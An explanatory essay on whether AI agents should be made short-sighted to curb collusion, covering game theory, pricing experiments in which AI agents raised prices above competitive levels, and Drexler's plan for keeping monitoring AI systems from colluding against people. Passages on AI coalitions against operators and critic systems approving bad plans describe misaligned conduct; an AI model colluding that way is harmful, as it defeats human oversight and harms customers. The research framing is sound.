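# Should AI agents be short-sighted? Why researchers on collusion and on cooperation disagree

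## What do the two views disagree about?

An AI agent is a computer program, today usually a large language model connected to tools, that carries out a job over many steps with little supervision. Agents write software, set prices, buy goods and check other agents' work, and many deal with the same counterparts repeatedly. These repeated dealings make cooperation possible. Two agents that share a database can each keep it in order because the other does, and two agents that set prices for rival shops can each keep prices high for the same reason. An agent that reviews another agent's code can approve bad work in return for a later favor.

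All of this depends on the agents giving some weight to what happens later. This raises the policy question of whether developers should build short-sighted (*myopic*) agents, which give little or no weight to anything after the present step or task. Such agents would have equally little reason to keep up a secret bargain or a useful one.

People who hold the *collusion-prevention view* think that preventing collusion among AI agents matters enough to justify limiting the agents' horizons. *Collusion* here means cooperation among agents that harms others or defeats a purpose for which people wanted the agents to stay independent, as in the familiar case of price-fixing. Safety researchers also worry that collusion could undermine efforts to make AI safe. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) points out that many promising safety methods use one system to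 test or supervise another, and so rely on the systems not working together. Eric Drexler's 2022 proposal for using very capable AI systems while keeping them from colluding starts from the same concern.

People who hold the *cooperative-AI view* think that developers should make agents better at reaching mutually beneficial outcomes, which often requires the agents to value the future. The name comes from the research agenda in *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020). *Foundations of Cooperative AI* (Conitzer and Oesterheld, 2023) gives an example of why good intentions in each agent may not be enough. Two agents jointly provide a service, and each picks a quality level from 0 to 7 for its part. The service is only as good as the worse part. Each agent cares mostly about the quality of the service but gets a bonus for being the one that did less, and this bonus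 can be made arbitrarily small by using finer quality levels. If both start at 7, each has a reason to drop to 6, then to 5, and so on. The only equilibrium (a pair of choices where neither agent gains by changing its choice alone) is zero quality from both.

Most researchers fall somewhere between these two views. Conitzer and Oesterheld write about achieving cooperation, but they note in a footnote that people do not want it in price-setting or in safety methods that pit AI systems against each other. Dafoe and colleagues devote a section of their agenda to the downsides of cooperative skill, including collusion. Hammond and colleagues define AI collusion as unwanted cooperation between AI systems, and they list caring more about future rewards among the dispositions that improve cooperation. These researchers recognize that patience can support both cooperation and collusion. They disagree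 about how large each effect is and whether anyone could get the cooperation without the collusion.

### Patience and the repeated prisoner's dilemma

Game theorists measure patience with a *discount factor*, a number from 0 to 1 by which they multiply a payoff for each step it lies in the future. They write it as δ, while machine learning researchers usually write it as γ. A patient agent has a high δ. At δ = 0.9, a payoff ten steps away counts for about a third of its value. At δ = 0.5 it counts for about a thousandth, and at δ = 0 only the present step counts.

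A payoff of c in every round, forever, is worth c + δc + δ²c + … = c/(1−δ). Slantchev (2004) gives a short proof in the lecture notes *Game Theory*: if z = 1 + δ + δ² + …, then δz is the same sum without the leading 1, so z − δz = 1 and z = 1/(1−δ).

δ can be low because the agent cares less about later payoffs or because the relationship is likely to end before they arrive. If an agent values the next round at 0.9 of this one, and there is a 50% chance that no next round takes place, the effective δ is 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45. Anyone who wants to shorten horizons could therefore make agents care less about later payoffs or have them change partners more often.

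The standard model of a bargain that each side would like to cheat on is the prisoner's dilemma. With the payoffs that Conitzer and Oesterheld use, it looks like this (the row agent's payoff comes first):

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **Defect** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

In a single round, an agent gets 1 more by defecting than by cooperating, whatever the other agent does. Both therefore defect and get 1 each, although they would have got 3 each by cooperating.

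Now let the same two agents play round after round with no fixed end. Suppose each follows a rule called *grim trigger*: cooperate as long as nobody has ever defected, and after any defection, defect forever. An agent that sticks to the bargain gets 3 in every round, worth 3/(1−δ). An agent that cheats gets 4 now and 1 in every later round, worth 4 + δ/(1−δ). Keeping the bargain is at least as good when

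3/(1−δ) ≥ 4 + δ/(1−δ).

Multiplying through by (1−δ) gives 3 ≥ 4 − 3δ, so δ ≥ 1/3. In general, the threshold is the gain from cheating once divided by the difference between the payoff from cheating and the punishment payoff, which here is (4−3)/(4−1) = 1/3.

The threat behind this bargain is credible because once both agents are defecting, neither can do better by cooperating alone. It is also the harshest threat available, since an agent can always secure 1 per round by defecting, so no rule can keep the pair cooperating in every round if δ is below 1/3. Gentler punishments work only if the agents are more patient. If the agents punish a defection with a single round of mutual defection and then return to cooperating, the defector gains 1 in the current round and loses 2 in the next, so the bargain holds only if δ is at least 1/2.

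A small change in patience can determine whether cooperation is possible, while a much larger one may make no difference. Fudenberg and Maskin (1986), in *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information*, give a version of the dilemma in which defection in every round is the only equilibrium for any δ below 1/2, but at exactly 1/2 many others appear, including steady cooperation. Conitzer and Oesterheld describe a similar jump in a model of agents on a social network, where cooperation fell suddenly from everyone to no one as the parameters changed gradually. They consider this brittleness a drawback of relying on repetition to sustain cooperation. It also matters for preventing collusion, because cutting an agent's δ from 0.99 to 0.5 would not break a grim-trigger bargain in Fudenberg and Maskin's example.

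A deadline also shortens the future. If both agents know which round is the last, both defect in it, because no later round remains in which to punish them. That leaves no cooperation to protect in the round before, so both defect there too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. In theory, then, a known final round prevents cooperation even between perfectly patient agents. But Fudenberg and Maskin proved that if each player assigns even a small probability to the other being "irrational" in the right way, a long game with a fixed end can support the same range of outcomes as an endless one.

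The *folk theorem* describes that range. In any repeated game, each player has a floor, which is the lowest payoff the others can hold that player to. In the prisoner's dilemma above, the floor is 1. Fudenberg and Maskin proved that with two players, any achievable pair of average payoffs above both floors can arise in equilibrium if the players are patient enough. (With three or more players, they needed an extra technical condition.) Steady cooperation at 3 each qualifies. So does an arrangement in which both agents cooperate in odd rounds, but in even rounds one defects while the other still cooperates. Their averages are then about 3.5 and 1.5, and the exploited agent, if patient, goes along because refusing would bring only 1. Permanent defection also remains an equilibrium at every δ. Patience therefore makes both good and unfair arrangements possible, but it doesn't determine which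 one the players reach.

Results so far conflict on whether language models behave like the players in these theorems. In *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (2026), models played a donation game, in which one agent decides whether to help another at its own expense, at discount factors of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.99. Most models cooperated more as the factor rose, and the pattern was clearest in models built for step-by-step reasoning. In the pricing experiments in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2026), patient pairs raised prices by 22% and short-sighted pairs hardly at all. But *CoopEval* (2026), which compared several ways to sustain cooperation among language models, found that repeated play helped about equally whatever the chance of another round. When the models could see one another's reputations, they cooperated more when future rounds were less likely, the opposite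 of what the theory predicts.

In the tournaments in *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (2025), Google's Gemini and OpenAI's models reacted in opposite ways when matches were likely to end sooner. As the chance that a match would end after any given round rose from 10% to 25%, Gemini became less forgiving: the rate at which it went back to cooperating after being exploited fell from 3.4% to 1.7%. At 75%, it defected. OpenAI's models became more forgiving as that chance rose, and at 75% they cooperated unconditionally. Gemini's behavior fits the textbook theory. The OpenAI models seem to have cooperated for some reason unrelated to future rewards, and a shorter horizon would not remove that reason, whether the cooperation was welcome or not. These were 2025 models, so the split between the two companies may well have changed since, but cooperation that does not depend on patience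 remains possible.

### A treaty and a cartel need the same patience

We can add a third party to the two-player example. This outsider doesn't play but is affected by the results, and gets 0 whenever the pair defects.

In one version, the two agents maintain shared infrastructure, and the outsider, who also uses it, gains 1 each round they cooperate. In another, the agents set prices for two sellers, cooperation means keeping prices high, and the outsider is a customer who loses 5 each round they cooperate. The total payoff to all three parties is 2 per round under mutual defection, 7 under shared maintenance, and 1 under price-fixing. People should therefore want the agents to cooperate on maintenance but not on prices.

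The patience threshold is 1/3 for both the treaty and the cartel. The inequality that gives this threshold leaves out the outsider's gain or loss because neither agent receives any of it. An agent too impatient to sustain the cartel is therefore also too impatient to keep the treaty.

The thresholds coincide here because the example gives both bargains the same payoffs, and real bargains differ. Suppose that undercutting the cartel once brought in 7 instead of 4. The price-fixing threshold would rise to (7−3)/(7−1), or 2/3, and agents with a δ of 0.5 would keep up the maintenance but fail to fix prices. Some intermediate level of patience might then prevent collusion, as the collusion-prevention view wants, with little loss of useful cooperation. But if cheating on the maintenance is the more tempting of the two, the same δ could end the maintenance and leave the price-fixing in place. To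 block only the harmful bargains, a developer would have to know the payoffs of the bargains an agent is going to meet and set δ precisely enough to fall between their thresholds.

Changing the payoffs directly is a more obvious way to separate the bargains. An expected fine of 0.5 per agent for each round of price-fixing lowers the reward for colluding from 3 to 2.5, which raises the cartel's threshold to 1/2 and leaves the treaty's at 1/3. But imposing the fine requires someone who can detect the collusion, and short-sighted agents are appealing largely because they might not need such close monitoring.

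### Three things called a horizon

The δ in these calculations measures how much an agent cares about future payoffs. Researchers and companies also use "horizon" for two other quantities, and much of the dispute comes from confusing the three.

When developers advertise "long-horizon" agents, they usually mean *task length*, or how long a job the agent can complete. METR, an organization that measures the abilities of AI systems, times skilled people on a set of tasks and then finds the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. In January 2026, METR (2026) estimated this length at about 4 hours 49 minutes for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, with a confidence interval running from under 2 hours to more than 20. Models have improved since, and in November Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) wrote in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the relevant abilities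 are also getting harder to measure. METR explains that the figure refers to human working time, not how long an AI can work by itself, and that a model that succeeds at a task usually finishes much faster than a person would. The figure measures skill and does not show whether the model gives any weight to what happens next week.

The *training horizon* is how long after an action a reward can come and still be credited to that action in training. In *myopic training*, developers credit each action only with its immediate reward. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith's report *Scheming AIs* defines the relevant period as the one over which training actively penalizes a model for failing to optimize. Consequences after that period don't directly influence how the model changes.

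The *preference horizon* is how far into the future the agent cares about outcomes. The folk theorem concerns this horizon, which need not match the training horizon. Carlsmith gives the example of a model trained to collect as many gold coins as possible in ten minutes. The model might come to want as many coins as possible within ten minutes or over all time. Both goals can earn the same reward during training, because the reward counts only coins collected in those ten minutes. *Open Problems with Myopia* makes the same distinction between myopic training and myopic thinking.

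Some common arguments look weaker once task length, training horizon and preference horizon are kept separate. Agents can now complete jobs that take a person days, but this doesn't show that they are far-sighted and can therefore collude, because task length doesn't determine what an agent prefers. A reassuring argument has the same flaw. It infers that agents must be short-sighted because developers reward each step separately, but the gold coins example shows how an agent's preference horizon can differ from its training horizon.

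A third argument, which is harder to dismiss, is that customers want agents for long jobs and so will never accept short-sighted ones. An agent that cared about nothing beyond its next action would be a poor choice for a week's work, unless something else supplied the foresight. In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) try to supply it from outside by training an agent to optimize over a short span while the reward for each step reflects an overseer's longer view of where that step leads. A middle position is an agent that cares about a task until it is done and about nothing afterwards. Its preference horizon would be as long as the job, so it could do the work and could also strike bargains with other agents that pay off within the job, but not ones that pay off in a later job. How much protection that gives depends on whether the dangerous bargains span many tasks or fit inside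 one.

### The beliefs that decide the policy

A *crux* is a belief such that a person who changed their mind about it would also change their mind about the policy in dispute. A simple inequality brings out the cruxes here. It is an illustration of how the beliefs fit together, and none of the numbers below is an estimate of anything. Shortening agents' horizons pays if

s·q·H > s·B + K,

where

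- H is the expected harm from AI collusion and from AI coalitions, a *coalition* being a group of AI systems acting together for an end that people did not set and would oppose. "Expected" means weighted by probability, so a 1% chance of a loss of 10,000 counts as 100.
- q is the share of that harm that needs patient agents. Collusion that comes from habit, or from agents that happen to want the same thing, falls outside it.
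- B is the net value of all the other cooperation that needs patience, among agents and between agents and people.
- s is the share of agents that actually stay short-sighted, after training has had its unintended effects and after companies have responded to what customers will pay for.
- K is the cost that people pay regardless of how many agents stay short-sighted, such as research, enforcement and weaker products.

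The left side is the harm avoided, and the right side is the useful cooperation lost plus the fixed cost. Here are the results for four sets of beliefs, with q = 0.5 and K = 5 in each.

| Beliefs | H | B | s | Harm avoided | Cost | Does it pay? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Serious threat, policy mostly sticks | 100 | 20 | 0.8 | 40 | 21 | Yes |
| Modest threat | 20 | 20 | 0.8 | 8 | 21 | No |
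| Modest threat, no useful cooperation lost | 20 | 0 | 0.8 | 8 | 5 | Yes |
| Serious threat, policy mostly fails | 100 | 20 | 0.1 | 5 | 7 | No |

Two people in this table reject the policy, for different reasons. The one who sees a modest threat would reject it even if every agent stayed short-sighted, since at s = 1 the comparison is 10 against 25. Better training methods would not change this person's mind, but evidence about the danger might, as might coming to think that patient cooperation is worth much less. The other person already accepts the danger and doubts only that the policy can be carried out. For that person, the comparison favors the policy once s passes 1/6, so an experiment showing that short-sightedness survives training could be enough to change their mind.

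Rearranging the inequality as s·(qH − B) > K shows which question comes first. If the patience-dependent harm, qH, is smaller than the cooperation at stake, B, no value of s makes the policy worthwhile, and raising s makes the result worse. Whether agents would stay short-sighted matters only if qH is larger than B. The share q is easy to overlook. Someone can be very worried about AI coalitions and still oppose shorter horizons because they think q is low, meaning that such coalitions would form even without patience. In the first row of the table, the policy stops being worthwhile when q falls to about 0.26.

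The main simplification is that harm falls in proportion to s. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma it would fall faster, because a bargain needs both agents to be patient. If agents meet at random and a tenth of them are short-sighted, both agents are patient in 0.9 × 0.9, or 81%, of pairs, so the policy disrupts 19% of bargains, both harmful and useful, instead of 10%. Replacing s with 0.19 in the last row of the table gives 9.5 in harm avoided against a loss of 8.8, which narrowly changes the answer to yes. Letting agents choose their partners has the opposite effect, because patient agents would then seek each other out. If a small group of them could do most of the damage, harm might hardly fall until nearly every agent was short-sighted.

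## Does a shorter horizon prevent collusion, and what else does it prevent?

Price-setting experiments provide the most direct evidence on q, the share of collusion that needs patient agents. Experimenters can set each seller's δ and compare the resulting price with the competitive price.

### Pricing programs that learn by trial and error

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, studied *Q-learning*, a method from before the era of language models. Two programs set prices for rival sellers. Each program keeps a table that estimates, for every pair of prices in the last round, how much profit each possible next price will bring from now on. After each round, the program corrects the entry it has just used:

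new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × (profit this round + δ × best estimate for the next round)

Here α is the speed of learning. Because δ is part of the learning rule, a program with δ = 0 learns only about immediate profit.

At δ = 0.95, the programs reached profits 70% to 90% of the way from the competitive level to the monopoly level, without communicating. After a price cut, they kept prices low for a while and then gradually returned to high ones, much like the punishments in the repeated prisoner's dilemma.

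Lower patience reduced collusion. The profit gain fell from over 80% of that gap to 16% at δ = 0.35, and the coarse list of available prices could by itself produce a gain of almost 12%. The decline was smooth, whereas in the simple theory full monopoly pricing can't be sustained below a threshold, here about δ = 0.4. Below 0.35 the gain rose slightly again. Calvano and colleagues think this happened because a lower δ also speeds up the corrections to the table, which can make the programs learn less well.

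A program that gives no weight to future profits may still fail to price competitively. *Artificial Intelligence and Pricing*, by Asker, Fershtman and Pakes, compared two ways such programs can learn. Programs that learned only from the prices they charged ended up at prices markedly different from competitive ones, while programs that also worked out what other prices would have earned ended up at competitive prices. Some overpricing therefore comes from how a program learns, and shortening its horizon would not remove that part.

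### Patient and short-sighted language models

Q-learning programs typically need hundreds of thousands of rounds to settle on a strategy, which made many economists doubt that they would collude in real markets. Language models need no such training period. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) put them in the same kind of market and told each one to maximize long-term profit. The agents could communicate only through prices, and nothing in their instructions suggested colluding. Prices quickly rose well above the competitive level.

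One version of the instructions repeated that the agent should focus on long-term profit, and another mentioned that a lower price would sell more units. Both led to high prices, but the first brought profits close to the monopoly level.

Fish and colleagues also tested whether thinking about future retaliation helped cause the high prices. They rewound a session to an earlier point, replaced the agent's written reasoning with a passage about avoiding price wars, and let the session continue. The agent then set substantially higher prices. This is fairly good evidence that concern about the future helped raise prices, and an agent without that concern should set lower ones.

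Keppo and colleagues tested this directly by writing a discount factor into the instructions. Their sellers were copies of a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, an openly available reasoning model. Each unit cost $1 to supply. With two sellers, the share of potential customers who bought from seller 1 was

e^((2−p₁)/0.25) / (e^((2−p₁)/0.25) + e^((2−p₂)/0.25) + 1),

where p₁ and p₂ are the prices and the final 1 stands for customers who buy from neither. The agents did not see this formula. In every round they saw their own past prices, sales and profits, usually the rival's past prices, and the plan they had written in the previous round.

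In this market, the competitive price, which is the equilibrium of a single round, is about $1.47. The price that maximizes the sellers' joint profit is about $1.92. Keppo and colleagues ran each experiment ten times, for up to 1,000 rounds each time. They ended a run early once the sellers' prices had stayed within 5% of each other for 100 rounds in a row.

| Sellers | Average price | Above $1.47 | Rounds until prices settled |
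| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Two short-sighted (δ = 0) | $1.47 | about 0% | 159 |
| Two patient (δ = 0.95) | $1.80 | 22% | 195 |
| One patient, one short-sighted | $1.62 | 10% | 141 |
| Two patient, one unable to see the rival's prices | $1.58 | 7% | 151 |
| Two patient, one a smaller model | $1.78 | 21% | 458 |
| One patient, one Q-learning program that had stopped learning | $1.51 | 2% | Never |
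| One patient, one Q-learning program still learning | $1.58 | 8% | Never |
| Three patient | $2.00 | 36% | 208 |
| Four patient | $1.63 | 11% | 542 |
| Five patient | $1.51 | 3% | Never |

The first two rows are the best evidence for the collusion-prevention view, because the two pairs differed only in the discount factor in their instructions. Taken alone, these rows would suggest that q is close to 1 for this kind of collusion.

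Fish and colleagues, however, report that their high prices persist when they instruct agents to discount the future, and also when they use GPT-5.2, which is much newer than their original models. The two findings may be compatible, because an agent can discount the future quite heavily and still have reason to collude. Keppo and colleagues prove for a simplified version of their market that sustaining a lower collusive price takes less patience. A moderate cut in δ would then reduce a cartel's markup, and only a cut to nearly zero would end the collusion.

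### Why one patient seller is enough to raise prices

When one seller was patient and the other short-sighted, the pair still overcharged by 10%. In theory, collusion needs both sellers to be patient, so one short-sighted seller should have ended it completely.

Keppo and colleagues observe that the patient agent settled at a price that would avoid further undercutting. Price leadership would explain why this was profitable. A short-sighted seller raises its price when its rival does, because the price that earns it the most in the current round goes up. A patient seller can therefore hold its own price high and let the short-sighted seller follow partway. The patient seller loses some customers, but the short-sighted seller's higher price makes up for that in later rounds.

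The demand formula gives the expected size of this effect. A leader's most profitable price is about $1.64, and a short-sighted follower's best reply is about $1.54. At those prices, the leader earns roughly 6% more than under competition and the follower roughly 30% more. In the run that Keppo and colleagues describe in detail, the patient agent averaged $1.65 and the short-sighted one $1.60. Leadership alone would put the average price about 8% above the competitive level, so it could account for most of the 10%.

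If this explanation is right, the mixed pair had no agreement to break. The short-sighted seller did what was best, or close to best, for itself in each round, and customers still overpaid.

Making a tenth of agents short-sighted prevents about 11% of the harm, barely more than the share of agents affected. The earlier estimate that it would disrupt 19% of bargains assumed that one short-sighted agent is enough to end a bargain, but pairs of one short-sighted and one patient agent kept about 45% of the markup of two patient agents.

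### Patient agents that failed to collude

Every seller in the last seven rows of the table had a δ of 0.95, but markups ranged from 2% to 36%. Patience alone was therefore not enough to produce collusion.

Hiding one seller's prices from the other reduced the markup more than making one seller short-sighted did. According to the theory, this is because a seller that can't see a price cut can't punish it, so the threat that supports collusion disappears. In the detailed run, the seller that couldn't see its rival's prices stayed at $1.60 whatever the rival charged. The rival first tried higher prices, got no response, and ended up undercutting at $1.55.

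Pairing a language model with a Q-learning program also kept prices low. The language model held its price steady, which its output described as an attempt to encourage cooperation, but the other program's prices kept fluctuating, and the language model eventually cut its own. A difference in size between two language models had almost no effect on the final price. The larger model set a stable price early, and the smaller one gradually followed it.

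In Keppo and colleagues' results, adding sellers weakened collusion but did not end it, even with five. Their comparison understates the markups in these larger markets because it measures every price against $1.47, the competitive price for two sellers. Under the same demand formula, the competitive price is about $1.37 for three sellers, $1.33 for four and $1.31 for five, which puts the markups at about 46%, 23% and 15%. Three sellers reached the full monopoly price for a market of that size. With five, prices never settled but were still well above the competitive level.

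### What a horizon written in a prompt can test

Keppo and colleagues repeated the main experiments with GPT-5-mini, a 2025 model from OpenAI, with five runs per condition. The order of the prices was the same, but the prices were much more extreme. Two patient agents charged $2.31, a mixed pair $2.00, and two short-sighted agents $1.05.

A profit-maximizing seller would choose neither extreme. The patient pair charged $2.31, far more than a monopolist would, and lost so many customers that each seller earned only about 7% more than under competition, compared with about 50% more at the monopoly price. The short-sighted pair sold almost at cost. Either seller could have more than tripled its profit in that round by raising its own price to about $1.33, as an agent that cared only about the current round should have done.

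GPT-5-mini seems to have responded to a low discount factor as if it were advice to price aggressively, and to a high one as if it were advice to keep prices up. Keppo and colleagues don't claim to know how the models process the instruction. That may not matter for competition policy, since customers pay the same price whatever caused it, but it matters more for a proposal to build short-sighted agents. The experiment shows that a sentence about the future in the prompt changes behavior, and whoever writes the prompt can remove that sentence. It didn't test what would happen if training had given the model a short preference horizon. The Q-learning experiments are closer to a built-in horizon because the discount factor, δ, is part of how those programs learn, but the programs have little else in common with today's agents.

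When Keppo and colleagues added an instruction to avoid collusion to the prompts of patient GPT-5-mini agents, without explaining how, the price fell from $2.31 to $1.04. The instruction worked as well as making both agents short-sighted, and it let them keep their long horizon. But it has the same weakness, since a firm that profits from high prices has little reason to add it and a regulator would struggle to check for it.

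Pricing games are also a limited model for the more serious worry that agents will form coalitions against people. The sellers in these games pursue a goal that people gave them, and their high profits please their owners while harming customers. A coalition against people would probably act against the wishes of the agents' own operators. It might also act only once. The threshold for price-fixing depends on a long series of later rounds, so we can infer little from it about a plan that would pay off in a single step.

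### Would a firm choose an agent that colludes?

Most of these experiments pair agents with the same design and settings. A real firm chooses its pricing agent knowing that rivals may choose a different one, and an agent that keeps its price high is easy to exploit. In *Algorithmic Collusion at Test Time*, Luo, Schoepflin and Wang (2026) examined whether collusion survives when firms choose their agents rationally and the agents have limited time to adapt to each other.

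They first trained 1,000 Q-learning programs in pairs, all with a δ of 0.95. They sorted the programs by how well each colluded with its training partner and how well it held up against an opponent playing the best response to it. Then they split up the pairs and had programs from different groups play each other at several learning speeds. They used the resulting profits to calculate which choices of program form an equilibrium.

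When both firms had the same costs, collusion survived. After 10,000 rounds, which is about three months for sellers that update prices every 15 minutes, the programs in one equilibrium got about 70% of the way from competition to monopoly. In another, where firms mix several types, they got about 50% of the way. Programs that had trained together could exceed 80%.

When one firm's costs were 20% lower, that firm did best with a competitive program, and collusion no longer persisted. Calvano and colleagues had found that collusion survives even larger cost differences, but both of their sellers used the same learning settings. The results seem to differ because here each firm could choose its own program.

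Giving firms less time to adapt also reduced collusion. With 3,000 rounds instead of 10,000, firms moved toward programs that were hard to exploit from the start, and the best program's average score against all opponents fell from 41% of the gap to 33%. This short horizon differs from the one in Keppo and colleagues' prompts, because the programs' δ stayed at 0.95 and only the time for learning shrank. The result gives some support for making agents change partners often, although the remaining collusion was considerable.

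Luo and colleagues found no sign that the trained programs backed their high prices with credible threats, meaning punishments that are in the punisher's interest to carry out. The folk theorem relies on such threats. If real collusion doesn't, a threshold calculated from δ may not reliably predict when collusion will stop.

They also ran a smaller experiment with GPT-5-mini, using six combinations of instructions and past experience, four possible prices and 50 rounds. They supplied the experience by putting records of earlier games in the prompt. Two combinations formed equilibria with nearly full collusion. In one, the records showed play against tit-for-tat, a rule that copies the opponent's last move. This agent could also restore high prices after a long stretch of competition, which grim trigger never does.

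Without any such history or strategic advice, GPT-5-mini mostly charged the competitive price. Fish and colleagues had found high prices with a similar prompt, but Luo and colleagues could not rerun that experiment because the original models were no longer available. In Keppo and colleagues' patient pairs, however, GPT-5-mini priced above the monopoly level. The set-ups differ in several ways, including the number of possible prices, so it's hard to tell what caused the gap. Still, a model that prices competitively in one laboratory and 57% too high in another doesn't have a fixed tendency to collude, and these experiments are unlikely to give a precise estimate of q.

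### Cooperation that stops along with collusion

*Talk, Judge, Cooperate* shows how shorter horizons affect cooperation that people would usually want. Nine agents played a donation game for 36 rounds. In each round, a donor could give up 1 unit so that a recipient gained 5. No pair met twice, so a recipient could never repay a donor directly. Instead, the recipient posted a public message about how the donor had behaved, similar to a seller's review, which the study calls gossip. Later donors could read these messages before deciding whether to help.

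An agent that refuses to donate saves 1 now but risks losing a gift of 5 later. Cooperation can therefore be an equilibrium if the game has no known end and δ is at least 1/5. Of the three values of δ the researchers tried, only 0.1 is below this threshold. Each figure below is an average over five runs.

| Model | δ = 0.1 | δ = 0.5 | δ = 0.99 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, with step-by-step reasoning | 0% | 80% | 100% |
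| o4-mini | 1% | 97% | 98% |
| Qwen3-235B | 4% | 36% | 69% |
| Kimi-K2 | 52% | 65% | 73% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, without step-by-step reasoning | 27% | 90% | 94% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 24% | 1% | 94% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 50% | 62% | 60% |
| GPT-4o mini | 100% | 100% | 99% |

The average across the eight models rises from 32% to 66% to 86%. OpenAI's o4-mini and the reasoning version of DeepSeek come closest to the theory: they almost never donate below the threshold and nearly always donate well above it. For these two models, a short horizon prevented useful cooperation about as thoroughly as it prevented price-fixing in Keppo and colleagues' first experiment.

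GPT-4o mini donated almost every time at every δ. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite hardly responded to δ either, and Llama 4 Maverick cooperated less at 0.5 than at 0.1. Some of the averages are also noisy, and the standard error for Qwen3-235B is above 20 percentage points at both of the higher values. In the tournaments in *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, OpenAI's models kept cooperating when games were likely to end sooner. Here, GPT-4o mini was the steadiest cooperator, but another OpenAI model was among the most sensitive to δ. Sensitivity to δ seems to depend more on the individual model than on the company that made it.

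The prompt may have made the agents behave more like textbook players than they otherwise would. By default, it explained how to check whether an agent would gain by deviating once in an endless game. When the researchers removed this explanation at δ = 0.99, most models cooperated about as much as before. The researchers report no such test at the two lower values of δ, where the explanation might matter more because an agent that has just read how to calculate the gain from defecting is more likely to act on a low δ.

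A known last round had much the same effect on the reasoning models as a low δ. When told that the game would end after 36 rounds, they donated at most 2% of the time, even with gossip. GPT-4o mini still donated 96% of the time and Llama 4 Maverick 54%. Patience alone didn't make the reasoning models donate either, since all four refused every donation at δ = 0.99 when there was no gossip. This parallels the pricing result in which a patient seller that couldn't see its rival's prices failed to collude.

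A second experiment in the same study simulated a market in which six sellers chose between high and low quality, and six buyers chose what to buy and then posted reviews. Low quality was cheaper to produce, so a seller that ignored its reputation would always choose it. With reasoning DeepSeek agents at δ = 0.99, reviews raised the share of high-quality goods from 11% to 99% and nearly tripled the buyers' average payoff. The experiment did not include short-sighted sellers, but reviews affect a seller's profits only through later sales, so a seller that gave no weight to those sales would have no selfish reason to respond to reviews.

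### The same δ in both games

These results allow a rough comparison of how a given cut in patience would affect collusion and cooperation. For Keppo and colleagues' two-seller market, the grim-trigger condition gives the highest price that the pair could sustain at each δ. At $1.73, for example, each seller earns 0.312 per round, while a seller that undercuts optimally earns 0.334 once and then 0.223 per round under competition. To sustain that price, the pair therefore needs a δ of at least (0.334 − 0.312)/(0.334 − 0.223), or about 0.2.

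| δ | Highest price two sellers can sustain | Above the competitive price | Can donors sustain cooperation? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | $1.92 (monopoly) | 31% | Yes |
| 0.3 | $1.84 | 25% | Yes |
| 0.2 | $1.73 | 17% | Just |
| 0.1 | $1.61 | 9% | No |
| 0 | $1.47 | 0% | No |

Lowering δ from 0.95 to 0.5 would have no effect in either game. Lowering it to just above 0.2 would cut the largest possible markup by almost half and leave the donations intact, which supports the collusion-prevention view. Below 0.2, the donors stop cooperating altogether, while the sellers can still overcharge by up to 17%. Removing the rest of the markup requires a δ of zero, which would also end all cooperation that depends on future rewards.

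The payoffs determine whether lowering δ stops the donations before it lowers the sellers' price. If a donation were worth 20 to the recipient instead of 5, the donors' threshold would fall to 0.05, and a δ of 0.1 would preserve the donations while limiting the sellers' price to $1.61. If it were worth only 2, the threshold would be 0.5, and the donations would stop before the sellers had to lower their price at all.

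## Would AI systems form coalitions against people?

Many safety researchers worry more about AI agents forming coalitions against their own operators than about price-fixing. If such a coalition could permanently take control away from people, even a small chance of it would make the expected harm very large. That would be a reason to make agents short-sighted only if the coalition depended on their caring about future rewards.

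### Drexler and Yudkowsky on very capable systems

Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his work on nanotechnology, thinks people can use powerful AI systems without trusting them. In *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* (Drexler, 2025), he proposes dividing the work among many systems. Some compete to propose plans and others look for faults in them. People choose a plan, specialized agents carry it out in small steps, and further systems monitor progress and report back. But the systems might all collude, with the critics approving bad plans.

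Drexler's answer is that the difficulty of colluding depends on how people set the systems up. He lists six conditions that help collusion and six that hinder it:

| Helps collusion | Hinders collusion |
| --- | --- |
| Few systems | Many systems |
| The plot works even if some stay out | The plot fails unless all take part |
| Similar systems, with shared histories and aims | Diverse systems, some with opposed aims |
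| Free communication | Communication through a few limited channels |
| Repeated decisions, with visible actions | Single decisions, with limited visibility |
| Everyone knows all of the above | Systems lack shared knowledge of their situation |

Only the row on repeated decisions concerns horizon, and it depends on the system's situation rather than its preferences. If a model answers one question and keeps no memory of it, other systems have no later round in which to reward or punish it, so the effective δ is zero even if the model cares about the distant future. Drexler considers this a natural way to run a question-answering system, but agents that keep notes and work for days don't run this way. Someone could still accept his argument and leave agents patient, relying on the other five rows.

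The first two rows need to be read together because the effect of adding systems depends on how many a plot requires. Suppose a plot fails unless every system joins, and each system independently has a 5% chance of refusing. The chance that all of them join is 36% with 20 systems and 0.6% with 100. But if any ten systems are enough, adding more makes it easier to find ten that will join. One critic of Drexler's argument made this point using the example of dictators, who keep their inner circles small because a rebel in a larger circle can more easily gather enough support for a coup.

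Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and researcher who expects very capable AI to be disastrous by default, challenged Drexler's 2022 version of the proposal. He thinks it would be hubris for people to expect to keep twenty AI systems from cooperating if all of them were much smarter than people and would do better by cooperating than by betraying each other.

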